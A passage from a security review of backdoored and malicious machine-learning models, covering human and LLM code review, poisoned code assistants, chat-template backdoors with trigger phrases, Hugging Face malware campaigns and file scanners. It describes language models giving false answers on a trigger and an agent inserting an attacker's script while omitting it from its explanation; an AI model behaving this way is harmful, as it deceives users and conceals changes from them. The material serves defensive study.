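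Neither study of architectural backdoors measured how well reviewers do when they follow the tracing procedure. The participants knew roughly what a backdoor does, but had to decide for themselves where to look. A reviewer who applied the procedure with enough time might do considerably better than 4% or 37%. This is the most serious gap in the evidence against human review, because the argument for reading the code depends largely on narrowing the search.

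The results also depend on the choice of backdoors. Langford and colleagues built six for the study and designed them to be hard to detect. That difficulty seems a fair match for a competent attacker's work, but the detection rate should be higher against careless attackers, who would leave more obvious traces.

Other conditions made the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers had already picked out the relevant files, but a real user would have to find them in a repository or among the packages a model depends on. Briglia and colleagues point out that their study measures only whether people recognise a backdoor in a file they have in front of them. The participants had also been warned, whereas an ordinary developer has no particular reason to expect a backdoor in the file she is reading. Her situation is closer to the first part of each study, where no one reported one.

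The 40% false-positive rate may be too high for a similar reason. People asked to find suspicious code may feel obliged to name something. More than half of the reviews in the image-classifier study were also of networks that contained a backdoor, and participants who believed they had found one may have become more suspicious of the next file. In everyday work, the same people would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss more backdoors.

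### Several readers instead of one

Supporters of human review can reply that a popular model has many users, and only one of them needs to find the backdoor. If each reader finds it with probability p, and the readers do not influence each other, the probability that at least one of k readers succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the average detection rate of 37%, a group of three reviewers would have a 75% chance of finding the backdoor, and a group of five would have a 90% chance. For the backdoor in GoogLeNet, which one reviewer in eight found, three reviewers would have only a 33% chance. At the vision-language study's rate of one success in 28 reviews, even ten reviewers would have only about a 30% chance.

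These figures are optimistic because readers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. The formula also counts a backdoor as found when a reader points to it without much confidence, which happened in about half of the successful reviews. An unsure reader may not publish a warning, or may withdraw it if the publisher offers an innocent explanation.

More readers also raise more false alarms. If each reader suspects something in 40% of clean networks, at least one of three will do so in 78%. Someone has to investigate every suspicion, and for a network with many unexplained numbers this can take much longer than the original review. Acting only when two readers independently point to the same lines might help, but it would miss backdoors that only one reader noticed.

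The calculation applies only to readers who are looking for a backdoor. If people who read the code for other reasons almost never report one, a model can have thousands of users and never be effectively reviewed. A hub or a large company could change this by assigning people to look for backdoors, at least in widely used architectures.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a long file within seconds, so it could provide a first check where nobody has time for a human review. Langford and colleagues tested this in January 2024 with two free systems, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. They gave each system the six backdoored networks from their user study and two clean ones, and asked about every network in three ways:

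- an open question, whether anything in the code was suspicious;
- a direct question, whether the system could identify a backdoor;
- a definition of architectural backdoors with an example detector, followed by the question whether the code contained anything similar.

GPT-3.5 identified a backdoor in one of 18 answers according to the results table, but in none according to the text. It mentioned the lookalike letters in one network but suggested that they might be a typo. When asked the open question, it listed five to ten harmless parts of each backdoored network as suspicious, as well as six parts of one clean network and nine of the other. A developer would have had to check all of these and would usually have found nothing.

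Bard did better. In the following table, "partly" means the answer would have helped an expert find the backdoor but did not identify it.

| Backdoored network | Open question | Direct question | Definition and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Partly | Yes | No |
| ConvNeXt | Yes | Yes | No |
| EfficientNetV2 | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | No | Partly |
| MobileNetV2 | Partly | Yes | Yes |
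| SwinTransformer | Partly | No | Partly |

Bard identified the backdoor in 8 of 18 answers, or 44%, compared with 37% for the human reviewers. Langford and colleagues write in their abstract that language models outperform humans at this task. That claim is generous, because it applies to only one of the two systems and depends on six files. In reply to the open question, Bard found the backdoor in GoogLeNet, which seven of eight people had missed, and named no harmless part of that network as suspicious.

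Bard's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. It identified five of the six backdoors in response to at least one of the three questions, but it identified no backdoor in response to all three. More information did not improve its answers. When given the definition and the example, Bard identified only two backdoors and twice refused to answer.

The wording also affected the false alarms. When asked the open question, Bard flagged five harmless parts of one clean network and four of the other. When asked the direct question, it flagged none in either and still identified three of the six backdoors. Two clean files are too few to estimate a false-positive rate, but the difference shows that a language model's detection rate means little without the exact question and the results on clean code.

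Google and OpenAI have since replaced both systems, so the failures of those versions are not evidence that a current language model would miss the same backdoors. A useful new test would include many clean networks with unusual but harmless code, since these caused most of the trouble for people. It would also need new backdoors, because the code of the original six has been public since 2024 and a newer model may have seen it in training.

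An adaptive attacker can test his file on any publicly available language model before publishing it to see whether the model flags it, an advantage he lacks against human reviewers. Detection rates measured on backdoors that weren't tested this way are likely to overstate how often models would catch such an attacker.

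## Whether users notice from the model page or from the model's answers

Many people who use a pretrained model never open its code. They see its page on the model hub when they choose it and its answers when they use it, so they could notice malicious logic in either place without special effort.

### What the model page tells a user

A model page usually shows the publisher's name, a description called the model card, download and like counts, and the results of the hub's security scans. The publisher writes the card, so an attacker can copy one from a legitimate model, and can also register an official-sounding account name. The hub counts downloads, but an attacker can inflate the count with a script that downloads the model repeatedly. Even so, Fogel and colleagues describe high download counts as an informal signal of safety among people who use redistributed models.

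The scan results can be wrong, even though they do not come from the publisher. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them, and screenshots of their pages suggest that they stayed online for more than eight months before researchers found them. They did not imitate a popular model, so the delay may be partly because few people looked at them.

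The page may also display something different from what the user downloads. According to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, an attacker can make a repository show a clean chat template online while the downloaded file contains a different one.

### Flagged models in developers' code

Flagged models appear in developers' software, which suggests that security warnings don't always put developers off. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for the 16,977 models in their security database and found 3,757 of them (22%) in at least one project. These models were mentioned 21,313 times across 5,040 repositories.

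Some of these mentions are harmless. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 occurrences, is a tiny one that Hugging Face uses to test its own software. Apart from test models, developers most often mentioned a text sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 repositories and 82 web applications hosted by Hugging Face. Other publishers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had switched to safetensors.

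Nguyen and colleagues also examined how developers load flagged models in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. None of the recurring patterns they extracted included a check of the model's origin or the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The conditions that the code did test before loading were practical, such as whether a copy was already on the computer.

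For the most common libraries, the researchers then looked for places in the code where the flagged weakness could take effect. They found 554, and in 553 of them no protection was active in the code. In 272, the developer had called a function that offered no protective setting, and in another 261, the developer had left the setting out or turned it off. Leaving it out means relying on the library's default, which may be unsafe.

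This is good evidence that developers use flagged models, but it does not show that they saw a warning and ignored it. A developer may have chosen the model before the database flagged it, or copied its name from a tutorial without visiting its page. Nguyen and colleagues suggest surveying developers to find out. A program may also mention a model in its code without ever loading it. None of the 289 models in the analysis of loading code was flagged for a backdoor, so the findings concern unsafe files, not hidden triggers.

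### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious Hugging Face repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The copy differed only in telling users to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems.

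The Python file began with decoy code that produced fake training output. It then called a function that was named like an integrity check but fetched a command from the internet and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this eventually installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message.

In less than 18 hours, the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and digits, 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and digits, and only ten fit neither pattern. The downloads also averaged nearly four per second.

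The download count does not show how many computers were infected, because a single script can produce thousands of downloads, and a computer could be infected only if the user ran one of the files on Windows. HiddenLayer advises only people who did so to treat their machine as compromised. Some press reports nevertheless treated the download count as a count of victims. In *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, Fadilpašić wrote that the malware had reached more than 240,000 computers.

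The download count is consistent with very different numbers of victims. There were 244 if scripts made 99% of the downloads and one in ten of the remaining users ran the file on Windows, but 12,200 if scripts made 90% and half of the remaining users ran it. Both scenarios are invented, but the published figures do not rule out either. *Фальшивый репозиторий OpenAI в Hugging Face занял первое место в рейтинге* (2026), a report in the Russian computer magazine Хакер, says the real scale of the campaign remains unclear. A count of the infected machines that contacted the attacker's server would be much better evidence, but HiddenLayer does not give one.

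The download count also doesn't measure how many people noticed the fraud, because it leaves out users who found the account name suspicious and left without downloading. Users could have noticed that the publisher was not OpenAI and that the card included an instruction to run a program. Anyone who compared the card with OpenAI's would have seen that this instruction had been added.

The case shows that an attacker can manufacture popularity within a day, so download counts, likes and trending lists are poor evidence of safety. The attack also seems to have been part of a larger operation. Some of the accounts that had liked the repository followed another publisher, and HiddenLayer found almost the same malicious file in six of that publisher's repositories. These had gone online on 24 April, about two weeks earlier, with names resembling those of well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.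 The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) links the attack to a server from an earlier campaign on npm, a hub for JavaScript packages.

### Professional developers with a poisoned assistant

A user who chooses a malicious model may still notice something wrong with its answers. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied this with programming assistants, whose answers a competent user can check line by line.

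In an initial survey of 238 people, mostly computer science students, about half (50.8%) said they always or often trusted tools that complete code while the programmer types. Only 12.2% said the same of tools that write code from a description. Their reasons mostly concerned whether the code worked, and only three people mentioned security as a reason for distrust. Of those who answered a follow-up question about poisoned training data, 91.9% did not know that such attacks existed.

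The researchers then invited 30 professional developers from three companies to a laboratory study. The participants had ten years of programming experience on average, and twelve worked in cybersecurity. Ten used a completion tool, ten used a tool that generated code from a description, and ten had no assistant. All of them could search the internet. The researchers did not tell the participants that the study was about security or that the tools were poisoned.

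Both tools ran on CodeGen, a language model with 6.1 billion weights. Oh and colleagues had trained it to suggest insecure code whenever a request contained certain ordinary terms, such as "sql query". Each participant had three tasks:

- Encrypt social security numbers before storing them. The tool suggested a fixed key, which anyone who sees the code can read, and a weak mode of encryption.
- Look up students in a database. The tool suggested a query into which an attacker could insert his own database commands.
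- Find the internet address that belongs to a domain name. The tool suggested a setting that could let an attacker run commands on the computer.

In the following table, the number in brackets is how many participants accepted the insecure code from the tool. The others wrote it themselves or found it elsewhere. One person without an assistant did not complete the encryption task.

| Insecure result | Generation tool | Completion tool | No assistant |
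|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Open to inserted database commands | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
| Open to inserted system commands | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

Participants with the generation tool ended up with the planted weakness in 33 of 40 cases, compared with 13 of 40 for the completion tool. Most participants with the completion tool started by copying code from websites, and the tool made no suggestion when they pasted in a complete passage, so the difference does not mean that they were more careful.

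Eight of the ten people with the generation tool chose a weak encryption mode, compared with only one of the nine without an assistant. This is the clearest evidence that the poisoned suggestions did harm. In the database task, nine of the ten people without an assistant also wrote an insecure query, so the task provides almost no evidence of harm, and the attacker would have gained little by poisoning the tool.

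Most participants checked whether the code worked, and the insecure versions did. Four of the ten people with the generation tool were not confident that they understood the code they submitted. Security specialists had no clear advantage. None of the eight who had a tool used a safe encryption key, and one explained that he had been in too much of a hurry. Another corrected the database query, filtered dangerous characters out of the domain name and tried to generate a random key, but gave up on that last step when he ran into errors and had little time left.

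The participants may have been more careless than they would be at work, since nothing depended on the code and more of them were used to C or C++ than to Python. A more serious limitation is that nobody used an unpoisoned assistant, so the study cannot separate the effect of the poisoning from the effect of relying on any assistant. Oh and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people who used an ordinary assistant wrote significantly less secure code, but another that found no increase in serious security bugs. Assistants have also improved greatly since 2023, so the study's acceptance rates are not a reliable guide to current ones.

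### How an altered chat template changes the answers

Oh and colleagues had to train a model to produce bad answers, but an attacker who alters the chat template can leave the weights unchanged.

The altered template searches the user's latest message for a trigger. If it finds one, it places a hidden instruction ahead of everything else. In the notation of Fogel and colleagues, slightly simplified, T is the original template, m the conversation, τ the trigger and π the hidden instruction. The altered template T′ then produces

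T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and adds "please answer precisely". The template then inserts an instruction before her question, telling the model to give a plausible but false answer. The user sees only her question and a date. The model has worked as its developers intended, since they trained it to give special weight to instructions in that position.

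Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, reports that the attack succeeded most often on models with high scores for following instructions, so choosing a better model does not protect users.

Fogel also writes that anyone who reads the template can identify the added condition. But according to the research paper, the addition takes fewer than ten lines in a template that can run to hundreds, and it looks like the legitimate logic around it. In the code-review studies, practitioners usually missed backdoors in architecture code even when warned. A template should be easier to judge because the hidden instruction may be in plain English, but this only helps a user who opens the template and reads all of it.

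### Fluent wrong answers from 18 models

Fogel and colleagues tested altered templates on 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They ran every model on factual questions with known answers, using either the original or the altered template, with and without the trigger "please answer precisely". Each of these four conditions had 500 questions.

| Model family | Correct answers, original template, no trigger | Correct answers, altered template, with trigger |
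|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| Average of all models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

Using the trigger with the original template, or the altered template without the trigger, changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

The researchers also added an instruction to the template for models to include a web address of the attacker's choice. With the trigger, the models included it in about 90% of answers when the address was visible, in 81% when it was hidden in a comment that a web page would not display, and in 67% when it was encoded. They never included it without the trigger.

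Three of the models were tested again in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, which are all programs for running models. The results differed from the original ones by less than 5% on average. All four programs apply the template before the model starts to answer, so switching between them does not protect a user.

The wrong answers remained fluent and close to the truth. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him, the clean model correctly named the priesthood. With the trigger, the answer changed to medicine. A reader who did not already know the correct answer would have no reason to doubt the wrong one.

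However, this experiment checked the answers against a list of correct ones and did not measure how many readers would notice the errors. Someone who knows the subject or looks up the source would catch many of them. She might still not suspect an attack, because the clean models also got about one question in ten wrong. She would have to notice that the errors came when she used a particular phrase.

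Errors are harder to notice when the model works as an agent and delivers finished work. Fogel and colleagues put an altered template into a model for OpenHands, a software-writing agent, and chose "make it production ready" as the trigger. When a developer used this phrase, the agent improved the application as requested but also inserted a line that loaded a script from the attacker's server. The agent's explanation of the changes did not mention that line. The script stole login data from people who opened the application.

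Some models leave a visible clue in their written reasoning. In AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, altered templates succeeded against Qwen3-8B in 19% of the attempts with a trigger. Each time, the model mentioned the hidden instruction in its reasoning and gave it priority before acting on it. A user who read the reasoning could have caught the attack, but many users may not read it, since people use agents largely to avoid following every step. Two other models, Mistral-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, carried out the hidden instruction in 61% and 69% of attempts.

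### The November 2026 campaign

In November 2026 attackers used altered templates to spread ordinary malware. According to 黃's Hong Kong report, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, the security group Malspark scanned more than 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories and found five malicious ones from two new accounts.

One account offered two language models in GGUF format, advertised as uncensored. The attackers had attached a malicious Windows program to the end of the model file, behind the weights. Programs that run GGUF models do not read that part, so the models loaded and answered normally. The attackers had also altered the template to instruct the model to begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, a Windows tool that carries out typed instructions. If the user ran the command, it extracted the malware from the model file and started it.

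According to the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, chatting with the model did not infect the computer. Once running, the malware could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

The attackers waited before changing the models' templates. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese summary, dates the first model to 14 November, the second to two days later, and the template change to 26 November. It also states that both files contained the malware from the start, whereas 黃 describes the early files as clean. Either way, the models gave no suspicious replies for at least ten days, so a careful user who tried and approved one during that time would have had no reason to object.

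The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 when Hugging Face removed them two days later. As with the fake Privacy Filter, these counts do not measure the number of victims. Anyone who downloaded one of the two models before 26 November received the old template. They would have seen the command only after updating the file, and would then have had to run it. None of the three reports gives the number of people who ran the command.

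This attack should have been fairly easy to notice, because it had no trigger and the command appeared in every reply. But the command looked like a technical fix, and people who run models on their own computers are used to entering commands they do not fully understand. The reports credit the discovery to Malspark's scan and mention no complaints from users, although some users may well have become suspicious and deleted the model without reporting it.

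When certain words appeared in the conversation, the templates in the other account's three models added an instruction to download and run a script. The attack targeted agents with command-line access, which could carry out the instruction without asking anyone, so it did not depend on persuading the user. The researchers could not establish what the script did. A user who let her agent run commands without confirmation might have seen nothing unusual in its replies.

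### Why good test results do not rule out a trigger

Before adopting a model, a careful user or company may test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. This is a sensible way to measure how capable the model is, but it cannot reveal a backdoor if the questions don't contain its trigger.

If a model answers n randomly chosen inputs without misbehaving, its true rate of misbehaviour on inputs of that kind is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). For 500 inputs, the upper limit is 0.6%. But the attacker can choose a trigger that the testers' inputs never contain, and the limit doesn't apply to inputs with that trigger.

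Even a trigger that people use naturally is likely to escape a benchmark. Suppose it appears in one of every 100,000 messages. The probability that a benchmark of 10,000 questions contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

If the trigger appeared once in a 10,000-question test, the wrong answer would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points, and nobody would notice. A service that handles a million messages a day would receive the same trigger about ten times daily.

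Users cannot realistically test every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases. Checking them all at a thousand tests per second would take about 32 years, and the trigger could be longer.

Testers can do better by guessing which trigger an attacker would choose. Fogel and colleagues point out that a good trigger must be specific enough to stay hidden and common enough for the intended victims to use it. A tester could therefore add typical requests, such as asking for precision or references, to questions that the model normally answers correctly. If accuracy fell from 90% to 15%, as it did in their experiment, twenty questions would be enough to reveal the drop, because the model would get about three right instead of eighteen.

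Testing works only if the tester tries the right phrase in the right situation. In the shopping-agent experiment, the template reacted when the latest message contained both "Card Number" and "CVV", the security code on a payment card. The agent behaved normally in all three tasks that never reached the checkout. A tester who did not want to enter payment details would also have seen normal behavior.

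Test results also depend on which copy of the model the tester examines. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack on the weights in which a model behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after someone compresses it to GGUF. The researchers demonstrated it on three language models and nine types of GGUF compression, including cases where the compressed model wrote insecure code. Good results for the original model are therefore no evidence that the compressed copy on the user's computer is safe.

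## The case for automated file scanning

Malware in a model file is usually easier to look for than a backdoor trigger. It has to make the user's computer do something, such as start a program or contact a server, and software can search for code that does this without knowing which question would trigger a wrong answer.

Most malicious models that researchers have found in public so far attack the computer that loads them, so a scanner searches for the most common known threat. It can check every upload before anyone downloads it, including files from unknown publishers that no expert would review. Scanning is also fast. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports a median of 0.07 seconds per model for PickleScan, an open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses. Users need no expertise, and a new detection rule protects all of them at once.

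The kinds of attack found so far partly reflect what people have searched for. The security company Protect AI reports in *4M Models Scanned* that it has checked four million models on Hugging Face, mainly for code that attacks the computer. People have searched far less for manipulated answers, so those may be more common than the known cases suggest.

### How loading a pickle file runs code

A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out one after another. Intermediate results go onto a stack, a pile from which later instructions take what they need. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, describe the instructions that matter for security. Loading an honest model involves steps like these:

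1. An import instruction names a function, for example one that builds a table of numbers. Python fetches the function and puts it on the stack.
2. Other instructions put the function's arguments on the stack, such as the size of the table.
3. A call instruction takes the function and its arguments from the stack, runs the function, and puts the result back.
4. After many repetitions, a stop instruction returns the finished model.

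An attacker can name a different function in the first step, such as one that passes commands to the operating system, and supply a command as its argument in the second. Python then runs the command in the third step, because the format treats building a table and starting a program the same way. This happens during loading, before the user gives the model any input.

### Comparing the instructions with a list

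A static scanner reads these instructions without running them. It compares the functions the file imports with a denylist of dangerous functions, an allowlist of permitted ones, or both. A denylist misses dangerous functions that aren't on it, while an allowlist flags every unlisted function, including those used by harmless models.

Some functions do not fit on either list. Python's getattr, which looks up part of an object by name, can help an attacker reach a dangerous function, but YOLO models, a popular family of object detectors, also use it when they are loaded. Qin and colleagues examined all 21 pickle files that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" in a large sample of repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They judged all 21 harmless, and most were YOLO models that used getattr in the ordinary way. The "unsafe" label may still be right for files in less popular repositories,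 since few malicious models are likely to reach that many downloads.

Qin and colleagues therefore built DITTO, a scanner that also follows what a file does with each imported function. It simulates the loading process without running anything dangerous, extracts the relevant steps, and has a language model judge whether they look like normal reconstruction. The researchers tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

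| Scanner | Files it could process | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The error rates count only files that the scanner could process. PickleScan's false-positive rate would probably be lower in everyday use, because Hugging Face either had no valid scan result or had raised a false alarm for 706 of the 959 harmless files. Fickling, made by the security company Trail of Bits, permits only a few basic Python functions by default and so flags nearly everything.

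DITTO's result also depends on the language model that makes the judgement. It made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker could try to influence the verdict through text in the file. DITTO resisted one preliminary attempt, but this doesn't show that it would resist a determined attacker.

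The same kind of list can also control loading. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has a weights-only mode that refuses any function not on its allowlist. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues tested this mode in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026). It blocked all 80 malicious models but also 96 of 254 harmless ones (38%). They point out that blocking harmless models may lead users to turn the protection off.

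### What safetensors removes and what it leaves open

Safetensors avoids the problem because the format has no instructions to import or call a function, so there are no functions to check for safety. The header lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights, and the loader copies the numbers into memory.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file came from a repository with 7.2 million downloads a month.

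Replacing every pickle file with safetensors would still leave other ways to attack. Digregorio and colleagues say that sharing only the weights shifts trust to the architecture code and the other software the model needs.

Configuration files cause a similar problem when the loading software builds program components from their entries. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in Keras, another machine-learning framework, that let a model in its supposedly safe file format run code even with safe mode on. Hugging Face added detection rules from Protect AI, but Digregorio and colleagues report that other scanners on the hub still did not detect the attack weeks later.

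Computation graphs pose another difficulty because some TensorFlow graphs legitimately contain operations that read files or exchange data with other computers. Ali and Case found that ModelScan and another scanner, ModelAudit, gave the same warnings for harmless graphs as for graphs that misused these operations. An architectural backdoor is even harder to flag because it can consist entirely of ordinary arithmetic. The altered chat templates described earlier also work without any forbidden function.

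### What Hugging Face scans

Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time a publisher changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. Siddiq and colleagues identify the scanner as ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. PickleScan checks pickle files, and TruffleHog looks for passwords and access keys that publishers left in their files by mistake. Hugging Face also displays the functions that each pickle file imports, according to its *Pickle Scanning* page.

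Three outside companies add their own results:

- Protect AI's Guardian looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats.
- JFrog examines any code it finds in a model file to determine whether it is harmful. In *Third-party scanner*, Hugging Face explains that this is meant to reduce false alarms, because such code "is not always malicious".
- VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs, has supplied results since October 2025. VirusTotal (2025) announced that users would see them on file pages before downloading.

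If a scanner flags a file as unsafe, Hugging Face displays a warning and advises the owner to remove the file. The user still has to notice the warning and act on it. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing warning does not mean that the file passed.

Warnings also lose value when they appear on too many files. Of the 8,859 popular pickle files with a valid result in the study by Qin and colleagues, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Users who see "caution" on about a third of popular pickle files have little reason to treat it as a sign of danger.

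Siddiq and colleagues found no documented automatic scanning on three other hubs, ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub, as of October 2025. At OpenMMLab, a small collection of computer-vision projects, maintainers review every contribution instead.

Researchers have repeatedly got malicious files past scanners, including on Hugging Face. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a successful test upload there.

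### Custom code on five hubs

Siddiq and colleagues measured how often models come with code that runs during loading. They counted a repository if its publisher had tagged it as containing custom code or if it included files that the loading software normally runs.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
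| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

Only a small share of models on Hugging Face use custom code, but banning it would affect tens of thousands of them. Almost two thirds of these models generate text, so a ban would mainly affect language models. Publishers created 4,898 repositories with custom code in April 2025, the highest monthly figure in the study.

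The researchers traced which Python files could run during loading, which left 67,009 of 128,487. They then applied four analysis tools. On Hugging Face, each tool reported something in 4.6% to 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, but most of the findings were weaknesses or oddities and not signs of an attack:

- Bandit, which looks for insecure coding habits, flagged 2,824 repositories. About 78% of its findings were assert statements, lines that stop a program when a condition does not hold.
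- Semgrep flagged 1,691 repositories, mostly for loading data in unsafe ways, for example through pickle.
- CodeQL flagged 1,894 repositories. More than 98% of its alerts concerned comparisons that might reveal a secret through the time they take.
- YARA, which searches for known malware patterns, flagged 2,562 repositories. About 83% of its matches were for a file format used in 3D visualisation.

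Some of Bandit's 10,097 findings about hard-coded passwords are probably false alarms too. Bandit treats variables with "token" in their name as possible passwords, but in language-model code a token is usually a fragment of text.

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that the YARA results are not clear evidence of malware. They also tried ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, which detected nothing in the code that runs during loading. Those scanners mainly examine stored model files, not the Python code around them, so the lack of detections is weak evidence that the code is safe. The study therefore shows that thousands of repositories contain careless code, but it does not reliably estimate how many are malicious.

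### Running the model and watching it

In dynamic analysis, the scanner loads the model in an isolated environment and records what it does to the computer. A program must send the operating system a request to open a file, start another program or connect to a server, and the scanner can observe these requests however the attacker has written the code.

Digregorio and colleagues base their tool, RE-MOAT, on the observation that harmless models behave very similarly while loading. For example, loading a model from a local file should not require contacting a remote server. They ran 600 harmless models they made themselves and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, checked the recorded actions by hand, and compiled a list of just 27 kinds of permitted entries. The tool reports any action not covered by the entries for the framework in use.

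Ali and Case instead look for harmful sequences of actions. Their tool, ModelShield, compares a model's actions with 195 patterns. It raises an alarm if a model reads a password file and then sends a similar amount of data to another computer, but not if the model only reads the file. Both groups tested their tools on a public collection from an earlier study of PickleBall, a tool that creates a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library. Ali and Case used 84 malicious and 252 harmless files.

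| Tool | Method | Malicious files detected | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| PickleScan | Static | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelAudit | Static | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| PickleBall | Allowlists | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |
| DynaHug | Dynamic | 84 (100%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelShield | Dynamic | 47 (56%) | 0 (0%) |

DynaHug flagged every file because it had learned normal behaviour from models that generate text and classified other kinds of model as abnormal. Running a model therefore does not guarantee a useful verdict.

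Many of the files ModelShield missed did no harm, so its 56% detection rate is better than it looks. Twenty-three ran without doing anything the researchers considered malicious, and 16 of these only printed a message. Another four crashed before doing anything, and one contained no malicious code. The remaining nine are more worrying, because they failed only because the environment was wrong for them. Four were written for Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux, and five needed software that was missing. ModelShield detected all five once the researchers installed that software.

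Digregorio and colleagues show how much these rates depend on what counts as malicious. With the original labels, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious models (26%). They then relabelled those 21 as harmless because none damaged the computer, and RE-MOAT detected all of the remaining 59. It flagged no harmless model with either set of labels. A user might accept a definition that requires damage, but a hub could reasonably remove a model that prints "hacked", since its publisher has shown that the file can run code.

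A scanner's results also depend on the setup, so its published detection rate is of little use without those details. In the test by Ali and Case, Fickling detected two malicious files and flagged every harmless one. Digregorio and colleagues found that it caught every malicious file and flagged 38% of the harmless ones, but they used a different version and applied its checks during loading.

Old test collections also make static scanners look better than they are, because the scanners' developers have had time to add the known attacks to their lists. Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 recent uploads to the model hubs Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle, and found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected only 29% of these and PickleScan 56%, far less than on the old collection. Fickling detected 80% and ModelAudit 93%. ModelShield's own detection rate can't be measured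 on these 41 models, because they are only the ones it found.

A second check shows more clearly what ModelShield misses. The researchers ran all four static scanners on 10,000 of the models and examined every file that at least one scanner flagged. Only 8 of the 565 flagged models were malicious, and ModelShield had found five of those eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading software before their code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

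Ali and Case classify two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the computer. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. It was presented as a language model that needed about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kB, which a user could have noticed by checking the file size. The other collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. By August 2026 the researchers had found two more real malware samples, one within an hour of its upload and the other after three hours.

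RE-MOAT produced few alarms on a large scale too. It analysed 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and flagged 23, all of which the researchers confirmed were malicious. They did not check the unflagged files for missed attacks, so this result supports a low false-positive rate but gives no detection rate. They also observed only the loading phase and left out about 12% of the files, which needed additional software.

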